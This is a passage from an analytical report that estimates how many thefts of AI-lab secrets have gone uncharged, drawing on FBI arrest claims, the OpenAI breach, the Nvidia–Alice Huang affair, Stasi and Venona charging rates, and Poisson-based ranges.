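Evidence on removals is limited. Patel told the subcommittee that the FBI's China program had contributed to 62 removals in 2026 by mid-May. A Justice Department presentation that July described this as a 933 percent increase, according to Citizen Portal's *Presenter lauds FBI counterintelligence, cites arrests, removals and cyber takedowns* (2026), an automated summary of the video. That increase implies an earlier figure of six. Removals may therefore account for a good part of the China caseload now, but if there were previously only about six a year, they explain almost none of the gap in 2020 or 2021.

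The charging probability, *p*, depends heavily on how many of the cases closed without charges involved a real offense. Suppose the FBI closes 800 China cases a year and 25 of them lead to charges. If a tenth of the other 775 involved a real offense, there would be about three uncharged offenses for every charged case. If half did, there would be more than 15. The published figures fit either assumption, so anyone who cites them as proof that espionage is pervasive, or cites the low charging rate as proof that the FBI mostly investigates innocent people, is assuming what share of the uncharged cases involved real offenses.

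### Patel's arrest figures

Since 2025 the FBI has mostly publicized arrests rather than caseloads. In *Oversight of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Patel (2025) told senators that all 55 FBI field offices had China investigations, but did not say how many there were in total. He has given at least five different percentages for the rise in arrests.

The 40 percent figure seems to come from an interview in February 2026. *China Bombshell* (Dunleavy and Solomon, 2026) reported it as an increase in Chinese espionage arrests, and Chinascope's *FBI Relaunches Hard-Line Anti-CCP Counter-Espionage Effort, Arrests Up 40 Percent* repeated it from the Epoch Times. The nearest figure in an official document is the 42 percent in Patel's May testimony, which covers all counterintelligence arrests, including those related to Russia and Iran. The 40 percent could be the same number, rounded and applied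 to China alone, or a separate count that the FBI hasn't published.

Two secondary reports give other figures. SC Media's *Arrests of adversarial nation-state spies escalate, FBI director says* reports 35 percent for North Korean, Chinese and Russian spies combined. MEAWW's *Kash Patel cites 40K violent arrests, blames 'open borders' for crime spike* reports 47 percent for suspects linked to China.

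The July 2026 claims were that the FBI had "neutralized 113 active spies" and that counterintelligence arrests had risen 53 percent. Citizen Portal traces the wording to a Justice Department video in which an unnamed presenter offered no supporting documents. El Imparcial's *FBI asegura haber neutralizado a 113 espías en Estados Unidos* (2026) had reported the same numbers two weeks before the video. In November, Patel repeated the 53 percent figure in a post on X, along with a total of 167 arrests in 21 months. The Russian state broadcaster RT noted in *В ФБР сообщили о 167 арестах за шпионаж при республиканской администрации* (2026) that he did not say which periods he was comparing.

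| Date | Figure | Whom or what it covers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 59 arrests since January 20 | "foreign intelligence operatives", for spying or smuggling dangerous substances | No comparison |
| February 2026 | Up 40 percent | People suspected of spying for China | Apparently the year before |
| May 2026 | Up 42 percent in 2025 | All counterintelligence arrests | Presumably 2024 |
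| July 2026 | Up 53 percent | All counterintelligence arrests | Not stated |
| November 2026 | 167 arrests in 21 months, up 53 percent | Counterintelligence and espionage | Not stated |

The totals let us estimate the base that Patel left out. If the 53 percent compares those 21 months with an earlier period of the same length, the earlier number was 167 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 109, or about 62 a year. This fits Patel's statement in September 2025 that counterintelligence arrests had already exceeded the previous year's total (Washington Times, 2025). His written testimony that day gave 59 arrests since January 20. So the FBI probably made around 60 counterintelligence arrests in 2024, and has made about 95 a year since, for all countries and all kinds of offense.

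From a base of 60 arrests, a 53 percent rise is only 11 more arrests than a 35 percent rise. A few large cases, or a decision to count smugglers as well as spies, could account for the difference.

The arrest rate also hasn't changed much under Patel. The 59 arrests up to September 2025 average about 7.5 a month, and the remaining 108 average about eight. Any jump therefore happened early in 2025, assuming both totals count the same things.

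"Neutralized" has no legal meaning, and the FBI hasn't explained it. The 113 may include the 62 removals. That would leave 51 people, almost exactly what eight arrests a month would produce between January and early July. The match may be a coincidence, but if the 113 does include the removals, more than half of the "active spies" left the country instead of facing a criminal charge, and no court tested whether they were spies. The number of removals also stayed at 62 from May to July, so the presenter was probably using an old figure.

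### Arrests depend on effort

The number of arrests depends on how many people are spying, how hard the FBI looks for them, and how often it arrests those it finds. All three can change at once. While Patel was reporting more arrests, the FBI was moving large numbers of agents to other work.

In October 2025, nearly a quarter of the FBI's roughly 13,000 agents were working on immigration enforcement, as were more than 40 percent of agents in the largest field offices. The Daily Herald's *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement* took these figures from FBI data that Senator Mark Warner obtained. The figures include only agents who spent at least half their time on immigration. Some of these agents came from counterintelligence, but the article doesn't give a number. A letter from the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi cites reports that counterintelligence specialists were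 rotating onto immigration cases, and that this gave foreign operatives more freedom to act.

The FBI has also lost specialists. CNN's Rabinowitz reported that Patel fired about a dozen agents and staff from CI-12, a counterintelligence unit in Washington, days before the United States launched a military operation against Iran in 2026. Her sources said he fired them for their part in the investigation of classified documents at President Trump's Florida home. Meng (2026), the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that funds the FBI, wrote to Patel about at least 10 dismissals.

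A former agent told Ingber, a journalist, that the bureau was "slowly chipping away" at its ability to counter China. He had resigned after learning that he faced demotion over his friendship with a critic of Trump, so he had personal reasons to be unhappy with the leadership. But other former agents gave similar warnings in Marcus's *‘Patel needs to wake up’*. Warner's data also support the part of the complaint about reassignments.

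Patel can reasonably reply that arrests rose anyway. If the FBI made more arrests with fewer agents, it may have become more efficient. Patel also told senators in 2025 that moving staff out of the Washington area would add investigators in 49 of the 55 field offices, whose work would include counterintelligence.

Arrests can also rise for other reasons while effort falls. A supervisor who is short of agents might arrest a suspect now instead of watching him for another year, which raises this year's count. The remaining agents might also choose easier cases. If a quarter of counterintelligence agents had left for other work while arrests rose 42 percent, arrests per remaining agent would have risen by almost 90 percent (1.42 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.89). It's unlikely that spying, or the agents' skill, changed that much in a year.

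Better counterintelligence can reduce arrests. The Bulwark describes how the FBI began responding to Chinese espionage in 2002 with preemptive tactics to block or trap foreign agents, instead of only hunting for spies already in place. For example, an engineer who reports a suspicious job offer after an FBI briefing may prevent a theft without an arrest.

Arrests also lag behind the investigations that lead to them. If cases that end in arrest last about as long as the average China case, many of the 2025 arrests came from investigations that agents opened in 2022 or 2023, under Wray. Ding's case moved much faster. Prosecutors charged him about three months after Google found the main theft, but Google had done much of the investigating itself.

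In May 2026, Patel asked Congress for 154 more counterintelligence positions and another $73.2 million. In October, news reports claimed that existing counterintelligence posts were going unfilled, which the FBI denied. If the reports are right, arrests could keep rising for a while as agents finish old cases, and the effect of the vacancies might not appear until about 2029.

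## Weighing claims from classified and anonymous sources

The FBI's totals at least come from named directors. Many of the more alarming claims about AI labs come from people who won't give their names, or from documents that the public can't read. Readers can't check such claims directly, but six questions help them decide how much weight to give one:

1. How would the source know? An engineer who attended the meeting where her bosses announced a break-in knows what they announced. She may know nothing about who the hacker was.
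2. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong? If someone says that a hacker copied a particular model from a particular lab in March, the lab can check its logs and deny it. Nobody can disprove "foreign spies are inside the labs", because it gives no lab, date or stolen item.
3. Is a second report independent? Ten outlets can repeat one newspaper story, and two newspapers can each have heard about the same memo.
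4. What does the source gain? An official may want a larger budget, and a former employee may want to embarrass the company that fired him. Such motives don't make a claim false, but a claim that costs the source something deserves more trust.
5. Does anyone with access dispute it? A doubt from someone who has read the same documents counts for much more than a denial from a press office.
6. Have later events borne it out? A real theft may lead to charges, a confession or a suspiciously similar product. If nothing of the kind appears for years, that counts somewhat against the claim.

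Whether reports are independent can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a lab has lost its model weights, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then sees an anonymous report of the theft, and judges that such a report is four times as likely if the theft happened as if it didn't. Her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A second report of the same quality from a separate source would raise them to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. If the second reporter only rewrote the first story, the reader's estimate should stay at 31 percent. The factor of four is invented and people will disagree about it, but they should apply whatever factor they choose only once for each source.

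### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their rules for written analysis, gives each term a range of probabilities.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
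| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, and it has its own scale of high, moderate and low. Analysts generally express high confidence when they have good information from several sources, though the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not well corroborated, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources.

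Likelihood is how probable a claim is, while confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. For example, a gambler can be highly confident that a fair coin has only an even chance of landing heads.

Suppose an analyst has records of 300 comparable thefts, 200 of which helped a foreign company, and a colleague has records of only three, two of which did. Both would call it likely that the next theft will help a foreign company, because both get 67 percent. If it helps an American company instead, the first analyst's figure barely moves, to 200 ÷ 301 ≈ 66 percent, while the colleague's falls to 2 ÷ 4 = 50 percent, a roughly even chance. The first analyst's original estimate therefore deserved much higher confidence, even though both estimates gave the same likelihood.

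The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them, for example by taking "high confidence" to mean "almost certain". "Likely" also leaves more room for error than it seems to. Three agencies wrote in September 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which on this scale allows up to a 45 percent chance that the government didn't know. But the agencies may not have been using the scale, since they were issuing a security warning, and anonymous officials who talk to reporters don't have to use it.

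### The break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, in a story that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

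Executives told the staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the break-in a threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

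The Times's account is strong even though it relied on two anonymous people. It gives the month of a meeting open to all staff, so many people could have contradicted it. OpenAI's spokesperson and its head of security both spoke to the paper, and neither disputed the break-in in the remarks it printed. The account also has some support from a named person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a manager at OpenAI. After the breach, he wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets, and he later alluded to the incident on a podcast. He had a grievance against OpenAI, which fired him in the spring of 2024, by his account for leaking, and he considered the dismissal political. But he had complained to the board before he was fired.

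The Times disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit gave it a possible motive to publish an embarrassing story, and also a good reason to avoid mistakes that the company could expose. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) adds no evidence, because it credits the details to the Times and its two sources.

The theft from OpenAI very likely happened, but any judgment about who was responsible deserves low confidence. The Times reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual, but not why they believed it. OpenAI had an interest in believing this, because a foreign government's involvement would have been much harder to keep quiet. State hackers also often try to look like someone else. The FBI might have recognized the hacker's methods from other cases, but nobody asked it.

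This theft belongs in *N* but not in *C*, since nobody appears to have faced charges. It stayed out of the news for 15 months even though the staff knew about it. A break-in known only to a few executives might never have become public.

### Gladstone's unnamed insiders

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) relies much more heavily on unnamed people. In it, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the federal government, ask whether the United States could protect a "Manhattan Project" to build AI far more capable than people from China. The proposal for such a project is popular in parts of Silicon Valley and Washington. They interviewed former hackers who had run operations for governments, data center executives, constitutional lawyers and experts in export controls, among others. They also toured an AI data center with former special forces personnel to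 look for weaknesses.

A former government hacker has broken into defended buildings and networks, so he can judge whether a lab's defenses would keep a spy out. But he has no special knowledge of whether Chinese hackers have already broken in, unless he saw the intelligence while he was in government. The Harrises' evidence is therefore stronger on how vulnerable the labs are than on how many thefts have occurred.

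Their claim about supply chains is the easiest to check. They write that American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and that an adversary could compromise many of them. Trade records and companies' purchase orders can confirm the dependence without secret sources. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that China has used such a component to spy on an AI lab.

The Harrises said officials and data center operators had told them that someone stole intellectual property in an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center. This is the claim most relevant to a count, but they did not publicly name the company, and their public account is too vague to show whether the theft is already on the list of cases. They also described an attempted attack on a component at another unnamed company's data center, which could have shut the site down for months. No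 company or agency appears to have confirmed either attack.

The Harrises also write in a footnote that the labs are "likely penetrated by other powers". A private firm doesn't have to follow the agencies' scale, so "likely" could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. "Penetrated" is even vaguer, since it might mean that one cafeteria worker reports to a foreign embassy or that a foreign service can read every file. Even a lab with excellent security couldn't disprove the claim.

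Two cases support the general complaint about weak security. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first upload, and a hacker read OpenAI's internal discussions. But both were public before the Harrises published in April 2025, so they don't show that the firm's sources could see something others had missed.

Citations by others can make Gladstone's evidence look stronger than it is. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares the labs' security to Swiss cheese and attributes Gladstone's "extraordinary inside access" to its relationship with the government. That access is a reason to take the firm seriously, but the article isn't a second source for what its insiders said. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had earlier met with insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and had found poor protection against espionage. Those findings aren't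 a second source either, because they come from the same firm, which may well have talked to some of the same people both times.

Gladstone advises the government on AI, so it benefits when officials worry about AI security. But its report is neither for nor against a national project, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Harrises' warning that weaknesses in existing data centers could doom such a project from the start also does little to promote one. A reader could reasonably accept their account of poor defenses and consider the data center theft plausible, but still leave it out of any count of known thefts.

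### The Nvidia allegations

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. According to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026), the Times said she had been in contact with China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, and had given it information. She had helped run Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a major Nvidia customer.

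Ten days later the Times described a highly classified memo on the relationship, drafted that spring under Secretary of State Marco Rubio's oversight. Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) quotes the story and points to a similar one in the Financial Times. Readers can't tell whether the Financial Times had separate evidence or had heard about the same memo, so they shouldn't assume there were two sources.

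Jensen Huang's testimony soon confirmed part of the story. Sam's *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship* reports that Nvidia at first described the pair's contacts as routine business meetings and that Beijing rejected the allegations as "groundless speculation". But according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026), he told a Senate committee on December 3 that he and Alice Huang had had a sexual relationship from late 2024 until early 2026. He had held a security clearance and had not disclosed the relationship to the government, which he said was on his lawyers' advice.

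The newspapers' sources therefore had real information about the relationship. That makes them only somewhat more credible about espionage, because investigators can observe an affair but usually have to infer that one of the two people works for a spy agency.

Jensen Huang also testified that he does not believe Alice Huang is a spy or an intelligence asset, and that he first learned of the suspicion from the media. His opinion is weak evidence, because he has a strong motive to deny the allegation and a competent spy would have kept the truth from him.

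Doubts from people who had seen the intelligence matter more. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story that draws on five anonymous sources, describes officials who agreed on the facts but disagreed about what they meant. Rubio's memo indicated that the ministry had recruited Alice Huang, potentially as an asset. The FBI judged that the intelligence did not show she was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA thought the reporting did not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or was passing it to China, but allowed that new evidence might emerge. The memo's word "potentially" is not a term on the agencies' scale of likelihood, and some headlines omitted it and called her a spy.

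Members of Congress and their aides heard a similarly uncertain account. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was unsure after a classified briefing whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to Political Wire's *Top Intel Dem Unsure if Alice Huang Is a Chinese Spy* (2026). His doubt is more persuasive than the White House's assurances because he had no obvious reason to protect a chief executive whom President Trump favored. But he may not have seen everything, since two of the people Reuters interviewed said the intelligence reports themselves had not gone to Congress.

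Two weeks later, officials told congressional aides that they still did not fully understand her role, according to Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). They reportedly had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed her to spy on Jensen Huang. Kanchwala's *Love, Not Spying?* adds that she had stayed in contact with Chinese intelligence during the affair. CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that the ministry may have been watching her, and that it sought information from her after the affair began. By that account, she was a target of Chinese intelligence, whether or not she became its agent.

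The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, first commented publicly on December 5. Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026) quotes the Times as reporting that he "broadly confirmed" the ties. But when an interviewer asked about them directly, he replied that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the intelligence services. That requirement applies to more than a billion people, so it can't show that Alice Huang was a spy. The CIA's analysts had already cited the same law to explain her contacts.

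Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, thought Ratcliffe's appearance had hurt Jensen Huang's defenders. He argued that Ratcliffe would have had little reason to discuss Alice Huang with congressional leaders if she had never endangered national security. But chip smuggling would be reason enough to discuss her, and one of Reuters' sources said the CIA's reporting had focused mainly on Megaspeed's diversion of chips to China. Ratcliffe also said that people with security clearances would have to disclose such a relationship, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns*. That criticism of Jensen Huang would be fair whether or not Alice Huang was a spy.

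By early December prosecutors had not publicly charged Alice Huang. This is only weak evidence of her innocence, because much of the evidence is classified and she may be abroad. The government is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, which the company denies. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). But confirming the smuggling would not show that anyone stole secrets.

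News reports describe Alice Huang as suspected of stealing secrets from Nvidia, but none identifies a secret she took. The case is fairly good evidence that Chinese intelligence targeted someone close to Nvidia's chief executive, but the public information isn't enough to count it as a theft.

### Why secrecy cuts both ways

Officials sometimes know about a theft but can't reveal it. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. American codebreakers later identified him from Soviet cables, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never charged him, because using the cables in court would have revealed that it could read them. It released the cables only in the mid-1990s, and Hall came close to admitting the spying before he died in 1999. An estimate of Soviet espionage based only on convictions would have left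 him out.

An accusation can also look solid until an outsider sees the evidence. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. Prosecutors accused him of sharing the design of an American company's "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films, with colleagues in China. The evidence was a set of emails, which Xi's lawyer showed to experts, including one of the device's inventors. They explained that the design in the emails was for something else. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September.

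The accusation against Xi lasted only four months because the government had to present it in court, where he could answer it. If the FBI had left it in a classified file, no specialist in superconductors would have seen the mistake, and an official might later have cited Xi's case as secret evidence that technology theft is common. It would therefore be a mistake to believe every such official, but also to always wait for charges, since that rule would have been wrong about Hall.

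Government officials can catch some of these mistakes when agencies with different interests debate the same intelligence. The National Security Council has traditionally held meetings for that purpose, but it holds them less often under Trump, according to AsiaOne. It held no cabinet-level meeting about Jensen Huang and Nvidia. The FBI, the CIA and Rubio had each reached a view of Alice Huang but had not formally debated their views before Nvidia's board removed its chief executive.

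## Calculating a range from a few cases

There are one or two publicly known charged thefts (*C*), so the estimate depends mostly on the charging probability, *p*. Nobody can look up *p* for AI labs, because any files that would show how many thieves got away are secret. But the files of some older spy services are now open, and historians can use them to compare the number of agents with the number who were prosecuted.

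### East Germany's agents in the West

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, also ran most of the country's foreign spying. About 3,000 West Germans were working for it in the late 1980s, and about 12,000 did so at some point during Germany's 40 years of division, according to Herbstritt's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik* (2017). After Germany reunified in 1990, the authorities investigated about 3,000 West Germans for spying for East Germany and charged about 500.

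Dividing 500 by 3,000 gives about 17 percent, and dividing it by 12,000 gives about 4 percent. Neither figure is exactly *p*. West German counterintelligence had failed to stop the 3,000, who were still at work when East Germany collapsed. The 4 percent is too low because the 12,000 include agents whom the police caught in earlier decades, but the 500 do not. By the 1990s it was also too late to prosecute most of the older cases.

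These prosecutors had an enormous advantage because the state that ran the agents had collapsed. Its foreign intelligence branch had destroyed almost all of its archive in early 1990, but some of its papers survived in other departments. Without the collapse, most of the 500 would presumably never have been charged. American prosecutors can't expect to read the files of China's Ministry of State Security.

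A much lower charging rate from the same prosecutions, 2.0 percent, is easy to misuse because it appears to cover only East Germans. A 1995 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court largely shielded them from prosecution. *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht* (Marxen, Werle and Schäfter, 2007) gives this rate and reports that prosecutors opened espionage investigations of 7,099 people between 1991 and July 1997. But the completed cases behind the rate total 4,079, which is 97.8 percent of the 4,171 East German citizens under investigation. The other 2,928 suspects roughly match Herbstritt's 3,000 West Germans, about one in six of whom faced charges.

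The East German cases also show that a case without a charge can involve a real offense. Prosecutors closed 42 percent of them under rules that cover minor guilt. The federal prosecutor dropped another 31 cases because a trial could have harmed the country or because the suspect had helped to avert a danger. He brought charges himself in only 13.

The Stasi's industrial spying is a closer match to theft from AI labs. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, analyzed a surviving database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Many of these informants were engineers in the middle ranks of Western companies, which is roughly the position Linwei Ding held at Google. The database records when each informant last delivered information, but Glitz and Meyersson could not determine why informants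 stopped. Because the data don't distinguish engineers who were arrested from those who retired, they don't provide a value for *p*.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a theft. The median informant delivered four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. Counting items instead of informants would make the total 64 times as large.

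The number of thefts is also a poor guide to the harm. The published version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the economic benefit. It estimates that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower. The figures in the 2017 version imply only 2 or 3 percent, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence.

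### Soviet agents in decrypted cables

Venona was the American program that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s, including those that exposed Theodore Hall. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr count 349 US citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who, the cables show, had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Investigators identified fewer than half of them. Haynes and Klehr list six spies from the cables who were prosecuted: Judith Coplon, Julius Rosenberg, David Greenglass, Klaus Fuchs, Jack Soble and Robert Soblen. Adding Ethel Rosenberg and the courier Harry Gold makes eight, or about 2 percent of 349.

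The 349 could be too high or too low as a count of spies. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) describes several hundred people whom Soviet officers claimed as "clandestine assets or contacts", and a contact may never have passed on a secret. But the codebreakers could read only 49 percent of the cables the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, and less than 2 percent of those from 1942. Other agents probably appear only in cables they couldn't read.

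Charges were rare even when the FBI knew whom to suspect. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of people. According to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), her information led to no espionage prosecutions because the FBI couldn't use wiretaps in court and never caught the suspects handing over secrets. To keep the decrypted cables secret, an FBI agent at Coplon's trial had to attribute his suspicions to a confidential informant. Appeals courts later overturned both of her convictions. The FBI matched Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, to a cover name in the cables, but he went to prison for perjury, so a list of espionage convictions would leave him out.

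The Manhattan Project is the part of this history most like a frontier lab, since it gathered valuable technical secrets and the people who understood them in a few places. Haynes and Klehr count five Soviet sources inside it. Britain prosecuted Fuchs and the United States prosecuted Greenglass, so the charging rate was 40 percent, or 20 percent in American courts alone. But the rate was still zero at the end of 1948. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from the decrypted cables, and his information led them to Gold and then to Greenglass.

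| Group | People | Charged | Share | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germans working for the Stasi in the late 1980s | About 3,000 | About 500 | 17% | Prosecutors had some of the Stasi's own files |
| West Germans who ever worked for the Stasi | About 12,000 | About 500 | 4% | Leaves out charges before 1990 |
| People with covert Soviet ties in Venona | 349 | At least 8 | 2% | Some may have been only contacts |
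| Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project | 5 | 2 | 40% | Very few people; needed broken codes |

These rates may not transfer to AI labs. They cover people who worked for a foreign service, often for years, while most defendants in the AI cases seem to have acted for themselves. The Stasi's 12,000 also include petty criminals and people who only watched an address. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union was an American ally and could post many officials in the United States. It also had help from the American Communist Party there.

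Technology has made spies easier to catch in some ways and harder in others. An engineer who copies files today usually leaves a server log, unlike one who photographed blueprints in 1944. But a hacker can now steal from a lab on another continent without recruiting anyone the FBI could arrest. The old cases therefore can't determine *p* for AI labs, but they do show that a charging probability of a few percent is realistic, even for spies whom investigators had unusually good means of finding.

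### Building *p* from four chances

A theft ends in a public charge only if four things happen. The lab has to detect the theft, somebody has to report it to the FBI, prosecutors have to charge a suspect, and the charge has to be public by the date of the count. So

*p* = chance of detection × chance of a report × chance of a charge × chance of publicity by now

Each chance applies only to thefts that have passed the previous step. For example, the chance of a report is the share of detected thefts that are reported to the FBI. Multiplying the chances is therefore correct even if the steps are related.

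The table uses one charged theft, Ding's. All of the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for AI labs.

| Assumption | Detection | Report | Charge | Publicity by now | *p* | Estimated thefts (1 ÷ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves are easy to catch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.39 | About 3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.036 | About 28 |
| Thieves are hard to catch | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.003 | About 333 |

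The top row might apply to engineers who copy thousands of files and then announce a rival company, and the bottom row to professional spies who photograph their screens and stay in their jobs. The middle value of *p* is close to the 4 percent for everyone who ever worked for the Stasi, but this is a coincidence and doesn't support that value.

No single input in the middle row looks extreme, yet 27 of the 28 thefts never become public cases.

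If the Google and Iran case also counts, *C* is two and every estimate doubles, to about 5, 56 and 667. The choice of row matters much more, since the highest estimate is 130 times the lowest.

In reality, *p* is an average over very different thieves. Suppose there have been two thefts of the easy kind and 50 of the hard kind. The expected number of public charges is

(2 × 0.39) + (50 × 0.003) = 0.78 + 0.15 = 0.93

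The expected number of public cases is about one, and a given charge has an 84 percent chance of being for one of the two easy thefts (0.78 ÷ 0.93). An analyst who assumed that all thieves resembled the defendant would use *p* = 0.39 and estimate about three thefts instead of 52.

### How much could be luck?

Even if *p* were known exactly, one case would leave a wide range for the number of thefts. Suppose *p* is 0.036 and there have been 28 thefts. The expected number of charges is one, but there is a 37 percent chance of no charges and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

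These percentages come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small, independent chance of success. If the expected number of charges is λ, which equals *N* × *p*, then

chance of no charges = *e*^(−λ)

chance of exactly one charge = λ × *e*^(−λ)

where *e* is about 2.718. The usual 95 percent range for λ leaves out values that make the observed count surprisingly high or surprisingly low:

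- At the lower limit, one or more charges would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving 1 − *e*^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.025.
- At the upper limit, one charge or none would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving *e*^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 5.57.

Dividing these limits by *p* converts the expected number of charges into an expected number of thefts. At the middle value, *p* = 0.036, the range is from 0.025 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 0.7 thefts to 5.57 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 155. Since at least one theft has occurred, the lower limit should be one.

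| *p* | Best estimate | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 3 | 1 to 14 |
| 0.036 | 28 | 1 to 155 |
| 0.003 | 333 | 8 to 1,857 |

The Poisson formula is only approximate when *p* is large, and an exact calculation lowers the 14 in the top row to 11.

A second case would mostly rule out the low numbers. With two charged thefts and *p* at 0.036, the range is about 7 to 201. The lower limit rises tenfold, but the upper limit rises by only 30 percent.

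The calculation also assumes that one charge doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful for espionage. Fuchs led investigators to Gold, Gold led them to Greenglass, and Greenglass implicated Julius Rosenberg. If several people at AI labs worked for the same foreign service, prosecutors might charge none of them for years and then all of them in a month. If charges come in clusters, the true range is wider than the one in the table.

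### When there is no proved case

There is no publicly known conviction for stealing a frontier lab's model weights, so the formula *C* ÷ *p* gives zero thefts whatever the value of *p*. An estimate of zero is obviously too confident. It is better to estimate how many thefts could have happened without producing a public case.

The chance of no charges is *e*^(−λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3. If the expected number of charges were higher than that, an empty record would be surprising. So the 95 percent upper limit is

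*N* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

At the three illustrative values of *p*, this gives upper limits of about 8, 83 and 1,000 thefts. Each is the highest number that fits an empty record reasonably well, not a best guess. An empty record is therefore fairly strong evidence against frequent theft if thieves are easy to catch, but very weak evidence if they are hard to catch. Zero thefts fits even better than these limits, so an empty record never shows that thefts have occurred.

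*p* has to match the category being counted. Since Ding's partial acquittal, there has also been no standing conviction for AI theft meant to benefit a foreign government. If prosecutors proved that intent in one case out of five, *p* would fall from 0.036 to 0.0072, and the upper limit would rise from 83 to about 417.

### Two thefts or fifty?

Suppose a skeptic thinks there have been two thefts from AI labs, and an advocate of tighter security thinks there have been 50. Both know about the one public case. Which estimate does that case support?

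To find out, compare how likely each theory made the evidence. If there were *N* thefts, the expected number of charges is *N* × *p*, and the chance of seeing exactly one is

*Np* × *e*^(−*Np*)

For the advocate's 50 thefts, this is 50*p* × *e*^(−50*p*). For the skeptic's two, it is 2*p* × *e*^(−2*p*). Dividing the advocate's figure by the skeptic's gives the likelihood ratio:

(50*p* ÷ 2*p*) × *e*^(−50*p* + 2*p*) = 25 × *e*^(−48*p*)

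The 25 is there because 50 thefts offer 25 times as many chances for a charge as two thefts do. The other part of the formula accounts for the missing cases, since 50 thefts should often have produced more than one charge. The larger *p* is, the more the absence of those cases weakens the advocate's argument.

The two theories explain the evidence equally well when the ratio is 1:

25 × *e*^(−48*p*) = 1

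48*p* = ln 25 ≈ 3.22

*p* ≈ 0.067

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of the exponential. The single case is evidence for 50 thefts over two if *p* is below 0.067, and for two over 50 if *p* is above it.

| *p* | Expected charges from 2 thefts | Expected charges from 50 thefts | What one public case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
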